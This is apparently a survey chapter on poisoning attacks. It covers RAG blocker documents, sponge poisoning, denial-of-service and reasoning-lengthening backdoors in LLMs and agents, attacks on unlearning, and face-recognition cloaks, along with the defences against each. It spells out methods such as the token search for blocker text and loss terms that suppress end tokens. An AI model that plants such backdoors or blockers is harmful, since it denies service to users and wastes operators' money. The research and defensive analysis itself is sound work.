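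*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) describes "blocker" documents, which stop a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system from answering a particular question. The attack doesn't change the model's parameters, though researchers often call it poisoning the database. One part of a blocker document makes the search software retrieve it, and can simply repeat the question. The other part makes the model reply that it lacks the information or that answering would be unsafe.

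The attacker finds the second part by trial and error:

1. Start with a short string of arbitrary tokens.
2. Replace one token with several alternatives and put each version into the database in turn.
3. Ask the question each time, and keep the version whose answer is closest to the desired refusal.
4. Repeat with another token until the system refuses.

The attacker must be able to add documents and ask questions, but doesn't need to know which language model or search software the system uses. A single document can be enough to stop the system from answering a question. The method doesn't rely on an instruction such as "do not answer", which a filter for hidden instructions might catch.

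The trial-and-error search produces strange text with high perplexity, so a perplexity filter is a natural defence. Shafran and colleagues also considered rewording the question, which may stop the search software from retrieving the blocker, and retrieving more documents so that genuine ones have more influence on the answer.

In *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), Suo, Shang and colleagues planted short, dangerous-sounding requests in ordinary language among the documents, such as a question about how to build a bomb. When the system retrieved one along with useful passages, the model's safety training made it reject the user's harmless question. The attack succeeded more than 60% of the time in many of their tests. It needed less than one planted text per question on average, because one text could block several questions. A perplexity filter is unlikely to catch such short, fluent sentences.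 An operator could instead screen each passage for dangerous requests before adding it to the prompt, but this might also remove legitimate documents about safety or crime.

Once an operator finds a blocker document, they can delete it and the system will answer again. Removing a backdoor that a model learned in pretraining takes further training, or in the worst case a new pretraining run.

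## Raising the computing cost of a model's answers

An attacker can leave a model's answers usable but make each one take more energy, time or money to produce. A phone's battery then runs down sooner, a car's camera system may react too late, or a company needs more servers for the same number of customers. Gibberish answers would make it obvious that the model is broken, but someone who tests only its accuracy may not notice this attack.

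The method depends on what makes the model use more energy or computation. For image classifiers on certain specialised chips, energy use rises with the number of non-zero values inside the network, and researchers have raised it by up to 57% in simulations. For language models, computation rises with the length of the output. One poisoned example in a fine-tuning set of ten made GPT-4o write more than 30 times as much, though only in reply to one kind of request. Most of the attackers in these experiments control the training process or publish the finished model.

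### Chips that skip multiplications by zero

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer, called activations, by the network's parameters and adds up the results. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. A chip can skip multiplications by zero and get the same answer with less energy. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Albericio and colleagues that 44% of a network's operations, on average, involved a zero. Albericio's group designed a chip that skipped these operations and used about half as much energy on several image networks.

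In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs designed to make a trained model do as much computation as possible. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that sponge examples often raised a language model's energy use and response time about thirtyfold. In one test, they increased a cloud translation service's response time from one millisecond to six seconds. Most of that effect came from making the model process and generate more text, not from reducing the number of zero activations. On image classifiers, Lintelo and colleagues later measured an increase of at most about 3% and could not reproduce the original results.

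Sponge examples are evasion attacks. The attacker has to compute them and keep sending them, and an operator who notices many similar queries can block the sender. Poisoning the model avoids both problems, because ordinary users' inputs then take more computation to process.

### Training a network to leave few zeros

In the main scenario that Cinà and colleagues consider, a company hands its data to a contractor and says what accuracy it needs. The contractor trains a network that meets the requirement but leaves as few activations as possible at zero. This is sponge poisoning, and its objective is

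$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, x, y) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in P} E(\theta;\, x)$$

The first sum is the usual training loss. In the second, $E$ estimates the energy the network uses on input $x$, and $\lambda$ is the weight the attacker gives energy relative to accuracy. $P$ is a small subset of the training set $D$. The attacker's program follows the gradient of both terms on examples in $P$ and trains normally on the rest.

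The attacker tampers with the training updates, without needing to change any picture or label, so somebody who can only contribute pictures can't carry out the attack. Cinà and colleagues leave open whether altered data alone could have the same effect. They limited the attacker to 5% or 15% of the updates, partly because a malicious participant in federated learning would control only some of them. The share made little difference to the results.

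The attacker would like $E$ to be the number of non-zero activations. But a plain count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as an activation leaves zero and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient gives training no direction to follow. Cinà and colleagues use a smooth approximation instead:

$$E(\theta;\, x) = \sum_{k} \sum_{j} \frac{\phi_{k,j}^2}{\phi_{k,j}^2 + \sigma}$$

where $\phi_{k,j}$ is activation number $j$ in layer $k$ and $\sigma$ is a small positive number. An activation of zero adds nothing to the sum. With $\sigma = 0.0001$, an activation of 0.1 adds 0.99 and an activation of 3 adds almost exactly 1. A smaller $\sigma$ brings the sum closer to the true count, but if it is too small the function becomes almost flat again and the attack weakens.

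Shumailov's group had used the $\ell_2$ norm for sponge examples, which is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. A few large activations can raise this norm more than many small ones. Activations of 3, 0, 0 and 0 have a norm of 3, while four activations of 1 have a norm of only 2, although they give a zero-skipping chip four times as much work. Raising the norm also works against weight decay, a common form of regularisation that keeps parameters small. The smooth count avoids this conflict because many small activations are enough to raise it.

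Cinà and colleagues tried the $\ell_2$ norm anyway, and energy use mostly stayed the same or fell. The attack did worst on VGG16, a large image network, with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits that the researchers sorted into eight classes by whether the person wore make-up, was smiling and had an open mouth. Accuracy dropped from 77% to 19%, and the network used about a quarter less energy than a clean one.

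The smooth count worked much better. The researchers report an energy ratio, which is the energy a network uses on a chip that skips zeros divided by the energy it would use without skipping. A ratio of 1 means the chip saves no energy. The table shows results for their stronger attack when the attacker controls 15% of the updates. The last column gives the ratio after the researchers tried to repair the poisoned network.

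| Network and data | Clean ratio | Poisoned ratio | Energy compared with clean | Accuracy, clean and poisoned | Ratio after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.922 | 1.23 times | 92.3%, 90.9% | 0.770 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.689 | 0.894 | 1.30 times | 88.0%, 87.9% | 0.713 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 0.767 | 0.967 | 1.26 times | 94.7%, 92.9% | 0.858 |
| VGG16, traffic signs | 0.708 | 0.956 | 1.35 times | 93.3%, 93.2% | 0.912 |
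| ResNet-18, CelebA | 0.673 | 0.978 | 1.46 times | 76.2%, 78.1% | 0.564 |
| VGG16, CelebA | 0.627 | 0.984 | 1.57 times | 77.1%, 79.7% | 0.555 |

On CelebA, the poisoned networks were slightly more accurate than the clean ones. Cinà and colleagues conjecture that spreading computation over many small activations produces a smoother classifier that generalises better.

The attack can at most cancel the energy the chip saves. Since the ratio can't exceed 1, the attack could have raised VGG16's energy use on CelebA by a factor of at most $1/0.627 \approx 1.59$, and it reached 1.57. All of these figures come from a software simulation of a zero-skipping chip. Ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip individual zeros, as Gu and colleagues point out, so a sponge-poisoned network should use about as much energy there as a clean one.

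### Variants, and measurements on a real computer

Later attacks need less access or are harder to notice. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues built an energy backdoor, which raises energy consumption only when the input contains a trigger. Lintelo and colleagues' SkipSponge directly changes a trained network by adjusting the constants that each layer adds to its sums. The attacker needs less than 1% of the training data to tune the changes, but energy consumption rises by only 1.4% to 13.1%. EvoWeight, a 2025 attack, targets federated learning on reprogrammable chips and raises honest participants' power consumption without lowering the model's accuracy.

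Gu and colleagues also cover variants that increase computation in other ways. Some networks have several exits and stop early on easy inputs when their confidence is high. Poisoning can keep such a network from ever using its early exits. Object detectors propose many overlapping boxes and then discard the duplicates, which takes longer when there are more boxes. A backdoored detector takes longer on this step whenever the input contains the trigger. These attacks don't depend on chips that skip zeros, so they could affect more devices.

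A large increase in one component can be a small increase for the whole device. Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for processing time, which also works for energy:

$$A_{\text{total}} = 1 + f(A - 1)$$

Here $A$ is the factor by which the attack multiplies one component's resource use, and $f$ is that component's normal share of the total. If a network accounts for 20% of a smartwatch's energy use and an attacker multiplies its consumption by 1.57, total use rises by a factor of $1 + 0.2 \times 0.57 \approx 1.11$. A 24-hour battery would then last about 21.5 hours, and the owner might blame its age. In a system with a deadline, a delay does no harm unless it makes the result late, in which case it may do a great deal.

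Measurements on physical hardware are rare. Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025), in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, trained small networks to recognise activities such as walking from phone motion sensors, with the attacker controlling either 10% or 100% of the training updates. They ran the networks on a desktop computer with a graphics card and estimated energy use with a software tool. Energy use and delay both rose with the attacker's share of the updates.

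This is weak evidence about wearable devices. Some of the energy readings were close to zero, which Hasan and colleagues attribute to the tool's limited precision. Accuracy also fell markedly when the attacker controlled 10% of the updates, so a buyer might well have noticed the attack. It also isn't clear why a desktop graphics card, which normally multiplies by zero as it would by any other number, should use more energy when there are fewer zeros.

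The same study tested pruning, in which the developer shrinks a trained network by removing its least important connections or whole units. Removing 10% of the units lowered energy use and delay considerably and kept accuracy about the same, but heavier pruning reduced accuracy. Pruning also made clean networks more efficient, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that it removed the attacker's changes. The reduction still helps companies that prune their models anyway before putting them on small devices. SkipSponge still worked against a related defence, which combines pruning with fine-tuning, unless the defender adapted it to target the constants the attacker had changed.

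### One long answer in a fine-tuning set

A language model generates one token per step, so an answer twice as long takes roughly twice the computation. The model stops when it generates an end-of-sequence token or reaches a limit on output length. Attackers can also send an unpoisoned model prompts that take a lot of computation, but this is an evasion attack, which doesn't change the model.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, first tested how much text models would write when simply asked for long outputs. They asked seven models to repeat a word, count, continue a recursive pattern, write a long article or print source code, requesting up to 16,000 words, lines or repetitions. The models often declined or stopped early, and on average they wrote fewer than 2,000 tokens.

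Gao and colleagues suspected that a model rarely writes an answer longer than the longest one in its supervised fine-tuning data, as Bai and colleagues had found in other work. Each fine-tuning answer normally ends with the end-of-sequence token. If no answer is longer than 2,000 tokens, the data therefore contains many examples of stopping by that point and none of continuing past it.

They tested this on GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which required at least ten examples. Nine were ordinary, and in the tenth the assistant repeated something at great length. Making that answer longer made GPT-4o's replies to new repetition requests longer, but its replies to the other four kinds of request stayed as short as before.

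In the full attack, the poisoned answer was as long as the model could write. The researchers then tried 100 repetition requests:

| Model | Average reply after ten clean examples | Average reply after nine clean examples and one poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 489 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| GPT-4o mini | 584 tokens | 16,384 tokens |

Every reply ran until the service cut it off at its limit of 16,384 tokens. Training on the poisoned example cost less than a dollar. On two sets of ordinary questions, though, the length of the answers and the scores another model gave them hardly changed. The poisoned models repeated what they were asked to repeat, but not the requested number of times, which suggests that they had learned to continue until they were cut off.

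Most other kinds of poison failed. With GPT-4o mini, one long counting example reached the limit when the researchers repeated the request from training, but not always when they changed the number. A recursive pattern, a long article and source code gave average replies of 396, 1,433 and 157 tokens, even for the requests used in training. With three or five poisoned examples out of ten, the recursive pattern and counting worked too, but articles and code still didn't. The attack seems to need a regular pattern that the model can continue without producing new ideas, since one long example doesn't simply raise a general limit on length.

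The single poisoned example is also less alarming than it sounds, because it was one of only ten, and a developer with ten examples would probably read them all. Gao and colleagues did not test one poisoned example among thousands of clean ones. The attacker would also usually have to send the costly requests, since few honest users ask a chatbot to repeat a word thousands of times. The most likely attacker here is someone who fine-tunes a model through a company's service and offers it to the public while the company supplies the computing power.

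### Removing the signal to stop

Someone who publishes a whole model can do more, because they control the training method as well as the data. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on data that was 1% poison, giving them a backdoor so that an ordinary question containing a trigger would produce a very long answer.

The simplest version of the attack deleted the end-of-sequence token from the original answers. This had almost no effect on three of the four models, probably because an answer without the token gives the model no example of either stopping or continuing, and the model has already learned from other data when to stop. A second version replaced the answers with short, regular patterns that also had no end token. The third and most effective version kept normal answers but added a term to the training loss that penalises any probability the model gives to the end token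 at every position in a poisoned answer.

| Model | Triggered reply, clean model | End token deleted | Repeating pattern, no end token | Loss that suppresses the end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 135 | 135 | 4,485 | 16,384 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 117 | 107 | 4,276 | 13,658 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 153 | 152 | 8,349 | 15,566 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 125 | 2,843 | 9,636 | 16,384 |

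The numbers are average tokens per reply on one of the two test sets. Replies without the trigger kept nearly the same length and quality. The pattern-based version requires only poisoned data, so a contributor might be able to carry it out if the developer's software let them omit the end token. The last version requires control of the training program.

Gao and colleagues also backdoored agents, models that act through other software. When triggered, a coding agent wrote a program that never finishes, an agent working in an operating system ran a command that only waits, and a shopping agent kept trying to buy a product through a button that did nothing. These attacks succeeded in at least 90% of triggered tests. The coding agent needed 1% poisoned data, while the other two had 20% in the main experiments. In these attacks, the model may write very few tokens, but the programs it starts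 or the actions it keeps repeating use up resources.

### Backdoors that lengthen reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Long chains are normal, so an attacker can hide extra computation there more easily than in a reply that repeats one word 16,000 times.

Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *BadReasoner*, built a backdoor whose strength the attacker adjusts by repeating a trigger word. The number of repetitions sets how many redundant steps the model adds. To create the poisoned examples, they had a capable language model add exactly one or two extra rounds of checking or elaboration to correct solutions without changing the final answer. They fine-tuned five reasoning models on 100 examples of each strength and 100 clean ones. In a further test, models trained on strengths up to three wrote still longer chains when the trigger appeared four times,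 so they had learned the general rule.

On Math-500, a set of competition-style problems, a poisoned 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote 778 tokens when the trigger appeared once, while a version fine-tuned on clean data wrote 246 for the same prompts. Without the trigger, the two versions wrote almost equally long chains.

But the backdoored model also got 72% of these problems right, while the clean one got 38%. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the extra reasoning may help. This is more likely because their baseline was also fine-tuned on short solutions. Most of these had fewer than 500 tokens, whereas reasoning models often write thousands on a problem. The training probably made both versions stop reasoning too soon, and the trigger restored some of the lost reasoning. A customer might be happy to pay for 532 more tokens if they nearly doubled the number of right answers.

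The second repetition of the trigger looks more like waste. Averaged over the five models, one trigger raised output length on Math-500 from 249 to 735 tokens and accuracy from 41% to 69%. Two triggers raised the length to 882 tokens, but accuracy stayed at 69%. Each dataset had only 100 test problems, so small differences between individual models mean little.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) aimed for much longer output in *BadThink*. Their attacker controls part of the fine-tuning data but not the training program. They used a language model to write and repeatedly improve a long passage that sounds like careful thought but doesn't advance the solution. They then put this passage before the normal reasoning in the poisoned examples. The trigger is a stilted version of an ordinary instruction to check one's work, so it doesn't look out of place in a prompt.

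With the trigger, six models wrote 7 to 18 times as much reasoning on Math-500 and 30 to 64 times as much on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Most of these experiments were on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. The researchers poisoned 10% to 40% of the fine-tuning data, and 10% was enough, but few outsiders could supply that much. They also compared BadThink with OverThink, an attack that inserts distracting puzzles into documents that an unpoisoned model reads. BadThink at least doubled the typical length of the reasoning in 94% of runs, and OverThink did so in 20%.

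The trigger left accuracy roughly intact in the two largest models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but often reduced it severely in smaller ones. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present the attack as leaving answers correct. On GSM8K, the reported change in accuracy was −82% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and −86% for one with 7 billion when the attacker used the longer passage. A user would soon notice answers that are both slow and wrong.

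The researchers also tested whether software could recognise the padded reasoning by its style, such as its vocabulary and sentence length. A classifier told it apart from normal reasoning 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Detection rose to 89% for a cruder version that just repeats the solution. An operator could detect the padding more simply by counting tokens, because the reasoning is 30 times as long as usual.

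### Making data expensive to delete

An attacker can also make a model more expensive to maintain. Privacy laws give people a right to have their data erased, and on a strict reading this right covers what a model has learned from the data. The surest way to comply is to retrain the model without the person's records, which is slow and expensive if requests keep coming in.

Certified unlearning takes less computation than retraining from scratch. The developer estimates how the parameters would have differed without the deleted record and adjusts them accordingly. The error in this estimate has a known upper limit, and a little random noise added in training hides errors below a certain size. These limits add up with each deletion. Once their total exceeds what the noise can hide, the guarantee no longer holds and the developer has to retrain the model from scratch.

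*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2021) describes an attack that exploits this approximation. The attacker designs records whose removal the approximation handles badly, contributes them to the training data, and later requests their deletion. These requests use up the error allowance much faster than ordinary ones, which forces the developer to retrain. In the general poisoning problem, $G$ is then the computation needed for deletion, not for answering.

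The attack is possible because the guarantee limits how much of a deleted record can remain in the model but not how much computation the deletion takes. It applies to developers who use this kind of unlearning, mostly with fairly simple models for which the mathematics holds. They can limit the damage by collecting deletion requests and retraining once for the whole batch, if the law allows enough time.

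### Token caps

A limit on output length works whether or not the operator knows about the attack. It stops the poisoned GPT-4o at 16,384 tokens. If typical answers have 400 tokens, an attack that always runs to the limit makes them 41 times as long when the limit is 16,384 tokens and 5 times as long when it is 2,000. The increases reported for such attacks therefore depend heavily on the operator's limit. Many operators set it higher than they need to. Gu and colleagues cite a count of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 allowed 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

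A low cap on output length also cuts off honest users who need a long report or have a hard problem. BadThink puts its padding before the real reasoning, so the model can reach the cap before it gets to the solution. The operator then saves money, but the attack still denies service because the user gets no answer.

Asking the model to be brief can't replace a cap on the length of each answer, because the model may not comply. When Yi and colleagues added a standing instruction to solve problems concisely, one trigger still doubled the length of the 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning on GSM8K, from 152 to 307 tokens. An agent can also keep taking short, useless steps without exceeding the cap on any one answer, so the operator also needs time limits on the programs the agent starts and a total budget for each task.

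### Watching the cost

Operators can also record how much computation each request uses and look into unusual requests. This should catch a reply of 16,384 tokens or a chain of reasoning 30 times the normal length. It would probably miss BadReasoner, because 778 tokens is not unusual for a reasoning model.

Sponge poisoning without a trigger makes the network use more energy on every input from the first day, so no request stands out and there is no sudden rise. To detect the attack, the client needs to know how much energy a clean network would have used. Cinà and colleagues argue that clients can't easily set an energy limit in advance, because the normal level varies so much between networks and datasets.

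In the paper's experiments, the six clean networks had energy ratios between 0.627 and 0.767, while every network poisoned with the smooth count had a ratio above 0.81, even in the weaker attack. A client who rejected any network with a ratio above 0.8 would have rejected all of these poisoned networks and accepted all the clean ones. Six networks are too few to show that 0.8 is a good limit in general, and an attacker who knew the limit could lower $\lambda$ to stay just under it. But that would also limit the harm, since the energy ratio for VGG16 on CelebA could then rise by a factor of at most $0.8/0.627 \approx 1.28$ instead of 1.57. An energy test takes little computation, and a client could run it alongside the usual accuracy test before paying the contractor.

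### Repairing the model

A defender can repair a sponge-poisoned network by fine-tuning it with the attacker's objective and the sign of $\lambda$ reversed, so that training rewards zeros instead of penalising them. On CelebA, this reduced VGG16's energy ratio from 0.984 to 0.555, below the 0.627 of a clean network, and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. It worked less well on traffic signs, where VGG16's energy ratio fell only from 0.956 to 0.912 and accuracy fell by three points. The repair also took about as much computation as training a new network. A client who hired a contractor because they couldn't afford to train a network can't afford this repair either, and Cinà and colleagues conclude that such a client would do better to discard the network.

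BadReasoner's trigger still lengthened the model's reasoning after Yi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 new clean examples. Fine-tuning on far more data, 100,000 harmless examples, almost removed the harmful-request backdoor from a Llama model. More data might remove the overthinking backdoor as well, but people who download a model can't tell in advance how much is enough. Downloading the original model is simpler if a publisher they trust offers it.

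## Altering photographs to hide a person from face recognition

A cloak is a small change to a photograph that is meant to stop a face recogniser from linking it to other photographs of the same person. People cloak their pictures before posting them so that anyone who scrapes the pictures can't use them to recognise the person in a later, unaltered photograph. Some cloaks worked very well against the commercial recognisers of their day. Cloaks protect people much less when uncloaked photographs of them are already online, and they often fail when whoever collects the photographs switches to a different recogniser.

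### How a tracker recognises a face

Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition, divide a tracker's work into five stages:

1. Collect photographs by scraping websites or using cameras.
2. Find each face, crop it and bring it to a standard size and position.
3. Train a feature extractor on millions of labelled faces, or license one from another company.
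4. Run photographs of known people through the extractor and store the features with their names. This reference database is also called the gallery.
5. Run a new photograph of an unknown person through the same extractor and look for the closest features in the gallery.

If $f$ is the feature extractor and $q$ the new photograph, the last stage finds the stored photograph

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x \in \text{gallery}} \; \cos\big(f(q),\, f(x)\big)$$

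and returns the name attached to it. Many systems report a match only if the similarity exceeds some threshold, and some return a list of the 50 closest photographs for a person to check.

A tracker can instead train a classifier on the gallery, usually by adding one layer to a trained feature extractor. The user's photographs are then training data, so a cloak poisons the classifier. A nearest-match search only stores the photographs' features without training on them, so a cloak leaves the recogniser unchanged and makes the stored photographs hard to match.

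Fawkes, the best-known cloaking software, was designed mainly to counter trackers that train on the user's photographs, while LowKey and FoggySight target nearest-match search. Wenger and colleagues, some of whom helped make Fawkes, classify all three as attacks on the reference database. Unlearnable examples instead interfere with training. When Fowl and colleagues applied their adversarial noise to the photographs of selected people, a trained face classifier recognised those people only 8% of the time, half the rate with error-minimising noise.

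Cloaking the photographs a person posts online doesn't affect photographs that the tracker gets from elsewhere. Clearview AI scraped more than 3 billion pictures from the web, but the FBI can search driving licence photographs from many US states.

### Fawkes

Suppose Ana wants to post some photographs without helping a tracker recognise her. Fawkes, by Shan and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Pick some people at random from a public collection of faces, and choose the one whose features differ most from Ana's.
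2. Pair each of Ana's photographs $x$ with a photograph $x_T$ of that person.
3. Change the pixels of $x$ so that its features move towards those of $x_T$, without exceeding a limit on visible change.
4. Post the changed photographs, keep the originals offline, and remove Ana's name from pictures that friends have posted.

Step 3 solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \big\| f(x_T) - f(x+\delta) \big\| \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \text{DSSIM}(x,\, x+\delta) < \rho$$

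where DSSIM measures how different two pictures look and $\rho$ was usually 0.007.

A classifier trained on these pictures learns to connect Ana's name with the other person's features. A street camera's picture of Ana shows her real features, so the classifier labels it with the name of whoever has the most similar features. The other person doesn't have to be in the tracker's gallery, but the gallery has to contain enough people for somebody to resemble Ana. In one test, the classifier misidentified the user in 68% of clean photographs when the gallery contained two people, and in over 99% when it contained more than six.

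The protection rate is the share of clean photographs that the tracker gets wrong. It was 100% when Fawkes and the tracker used the same extractor. When they used different extractors, the cloaks moved the features much less. Shan and colleagues solved this by designing the cloaks on an extractor they had first made more robust through adversarial training. A cloak that moves the features of such an extractor usually moves those of other extractors too. These robust cloaks had protection rates of 95% or more against four extractors, and 100% when the tracker trained a network from scratch.

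The researchers tested commercial services by uploading 50 cloaked photographs of one co-author and then searching with 32 clean ones. Ordinary cloaks had a protection rate of 100% on Microsoft Azure, 34% on Amazon Rekognition and 0% on Face++, a Chinese service. Robust cloaks reached 100% on all three. The test covered only one person and used a very small gallery.

Blurring or compressing the cloaked pictures, or adding noise to them, reduced the tracker's accuracy on everyone more than it reduced the protection. A tracker with a much more robust model cut the protection rate to 64%. A more visible cloak brought it back to 100%, but the user would have to know that she needed one before posting the picture.

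Clean photographs are a bigger problem. When more than 15% of the user's photographs in the training set were clean, the protection rate fell below 39%. Shan and colleagues suggest opening a second account under another name and filling it with pictures of a different, possibly computer-generated, face. Fawkes alters these pictures so that their features match those of the user's real face. The classifier then learns two names for similar features and often picks the wrong one. With one such account, the protection rate stayed above 87% as long as less than 31% of the user's photographs were clean. In that test, the user knew the tracker's feature extractor. When the researchers designed the extra pictures to work against four possible extractors at once, the protection rate averaged above 65%.

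### LowKey

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, criticised these tests because large recognisers generally don't train on each person's photographs, and because the police often look through a list of matches instead of trusting the first one. Their own software pushes a photograph's features away from the original, without choosing another person to imitate. In outline, it looks for the altered photograph $x'$ that solves

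$$\max_{x'} \; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \|f_i(x) - f_i(x')\|^2 + \|f_i(x) - f_i(B(x'))\|^2 \Big) - \alpha\, \text{LPIPS}(x, x')$$

Using $n = 4$ extractors $f_i$ makes the change more likely to work on one the designers have never seen. $B$ blurs the picture, which favours changes that survive smoothing. LPIPS, weighted by $\alpha$, is another measure of visible difference. The calculation includes finding and cropping the face because commercial systems do that first.

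Cherepanova and colleagues altered the gallery photographs of 100 of 530 celebrities and searched with unaltered ones. For the Amazon test, they added a million pictures of other people to the gallery. The table shows how often each service found the right person.

| Gallery photographs of the protected people | Microsoft, first match | Amazon, first match | Amazon, 50 closest |
|---|---|---|---|
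| Clean | 90.5% | 93.7% | 95.4% |
| Fawkes | 74.2% | 77.5% | 94.9% |
| LowKey | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Clean, full-size | 86.0% | 89.0% | 98.5% |
| LowKey, full-size | 0.0% | 11.0% | 32.5% |

The Fawkes results are far worse than those its makers reported. The larger test is more convincing because it covers 100 people instead of one. It also used Fawkes's released code at the highest setting, though in the original version, which the makers updated a few months later.

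LowKey's first result overstates the protection most users would get, because people normally post full-size pictures. In full-size tests, which covered only ten people, Amazon's 50 closest matches still included the right person 32.5% of the time. That share fell to 11% when the gallery held only five photographs of each person, so LowKey users would also benefit from posting fewer pictures.

The changes are visible. LowKey adds spots and texture to the skin, and Fawkes at its highest setting can add lines on the nose or something like a moustache. Making LowKey's changes slightly fainter raised Amazon's success rate in the 50-match test from 2.4% to 17.2%.

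### FoggySight and other people's decoys

Neither tool can alter a photograph that a tracker already has. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) proposes hiding such photographs among decoys. Volunteers alter pictures of themselves so that the features resemble Ana's, and post them under their own names. A search for Ana's face then returns pictures of many different people as the closest matches.

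To hide a person, the volunteers' decoy photographs must have features closer to those of a new photograph of that person than the person's own old photographs do. Evtimov and colleagues compared several choices of what the decoys should imitate, using photographs of 19 people and a recogniser whose parameters the volunteers knew. When every volunteer imitated the same photograph of the protected person, that person was still the first match in 80% to 90% of searches. When each volunteer imitated a random photograph of the person, this fell to about 20%. Imitating the average of the person's features was slightly less effective at preventing a correct first match but needed fewer decoys.

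Volunteers who know how the recogniser works need two to four decoys for every clean photograph. Against Azure, whose workings they didn't know, volunteers needed 36 decoys per clean photograph, and much larger changes to the pictures, to get the identification rate below 10%.

The scheme also puts volunteers at risk. If one of them supplies most of the decoys, the police or a stalker may mistake that volunteer for Ana, so the organisers have to spread the work evenly. Evtimov and colleagues recommend FoggySight for creating doubt about who is in a picture, but say it isn't enough for people who must not be found.

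### Publishing first, choosing second

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue that no cloak of this kind can protect people for long. They describe the contest as a game in rounds. In each round, the user publishes some altered photographs and the tracker saves copies. The user can improve the cloak in the next round but can't change the copies already saved. The tracker can choose a new training method at any time and apply it to everything it has saved.

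A cloak has to work against every recogniser that anyone builds for as long as the user's face stays recognisable. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite evidence that a system trained on pictures of somebody at 20 can still recognise them at 30. Once the tracker has one method that works on the old cloaks, it can ignore the user's newer pictures. Unlike in an ordinary arms race, the user then can't restore the lost protection with a better cloak.

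They also think cloaks can leave people worse off, because someone who would otherwise have posted no photographs may trust the software and post some.

#### Training on cloaked faces

Fawkes and LowKey were free for anyone to use, including trackers. In their first experiment, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues simulated a tracker who takes advantage of this. They used photographs of 530 celebrities and a nearest-match search. They cloaked all the gallery pictures of one celebrity at a time and averaged the results over 20 such users.

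An ordinary extractor misidentified these users in 55% to 77% of clean photographs, compared with 8% for people without cloaks. The researchers then used the cloaking tools on pictures of up to 265 other celebrities and fine-tuned the extractor on the original and cloaked versions, labeled with the same name. This taught it to give a face similar features with or without a cloak. The error rate for cloaked users dropped to between 5% and 8%, no worse than for anyone else, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary published by a machine learning conference. The extractor also resisted cloaks on a second set of faces that it hadn't trained on.

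A tracker can also detect cloaked photographs and discard them. A detector trained on clean and cloaked photographs of 25 people distinguished the two kinds in photographs of 20 other people with 99.8% accuracy. A detector trained only on Fawkes pictures recognised LowKey pictures almost as well, but one trained on LowKey missed more than half of the Fawkes pictures. LightShed later exploited the same weakness, that the tools are public, against Glaze and Nightshade. Detection also creates a risk for users, because the police might take an interest in people who are trying to hide.

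#### Waiting for a better extractor

In the second experiment, which needed no knowledge of cloaks, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried different extractors on the cloaked pictures. The original Fawkes, released in July 2020, worked only against the extractor its makers had used to design it. The April 2021 update had a protection rate of 100% against its own new surrogate extractor and worked on several older extractors, but failed against MagFace, a newer one. LowKey fooled MagFace but was much less effective against an extractor that the researchers built from CLIP, OpenAI's general image model. That extractor got about 8% of ordinary photographs wrong, and 16% when the gallery pictures had LowKey cloaks.

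Updating the software didn't help people who had used the old version. The new cloak had fooled one extractor every time, but that extractor was wrong only 6% of the time when half of a user's pictures had the original Fawkes cloak and half had the new one.

These tests show that cloaks often fail on extractors they weren't designed for. They are weaker evidence that cloaks decay with age, because MagFace came out a month before the Fawkes update, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey. For a longer comparison, the researchers altered ordinary ImageNet pictures to fool four networks from 2015 and earlier, then tried them on later networks. A network from December 2015 classified 8% of the altered pictures correctly, one from 2018 classified 49%, and one from October 2020 classified 57%, though one from 2019 classified only 26%. Even so, a tracker who waits can pick the best network available,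 and doesn't need every new one to resist the cloak.

The experiments favoured the tracker by using tidy collections with correct names and only one cloaked user at a time, but they also helped the user, because all of the user's gallery pictures were cloaked and the tracker had to get the name right on the first guess.

### Replies to the objection

Evtimov and colleagues had expected trackers to avoid robust networks, because robustness usually reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures and most people don't use cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this loss of accuracy by having the tracker run its most accurate recogniser first, and the robust one only if the best match is weak. Fewer than 2% of clean photographs needed the second step, and the combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone, which was right 96.6% of the time.

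The 2020 Fawkes paper acknowledges that the tool isn't future-proof and calls it a first step. Ben Zhao, who helped create Fawkes, told his department's news service, UChicago CS, that he expected short-term countermeasures but thought such tools would have a lasting role. His colleague Emily Wenger said in an *MIT Technology Review* article, reposted by UChicago CS, that companies would still exploit loopholes in regulation and that tools like Fawkes give people some power they didn't have before. Neither remark explains how a photograph posted today could resist a recogniser built later.

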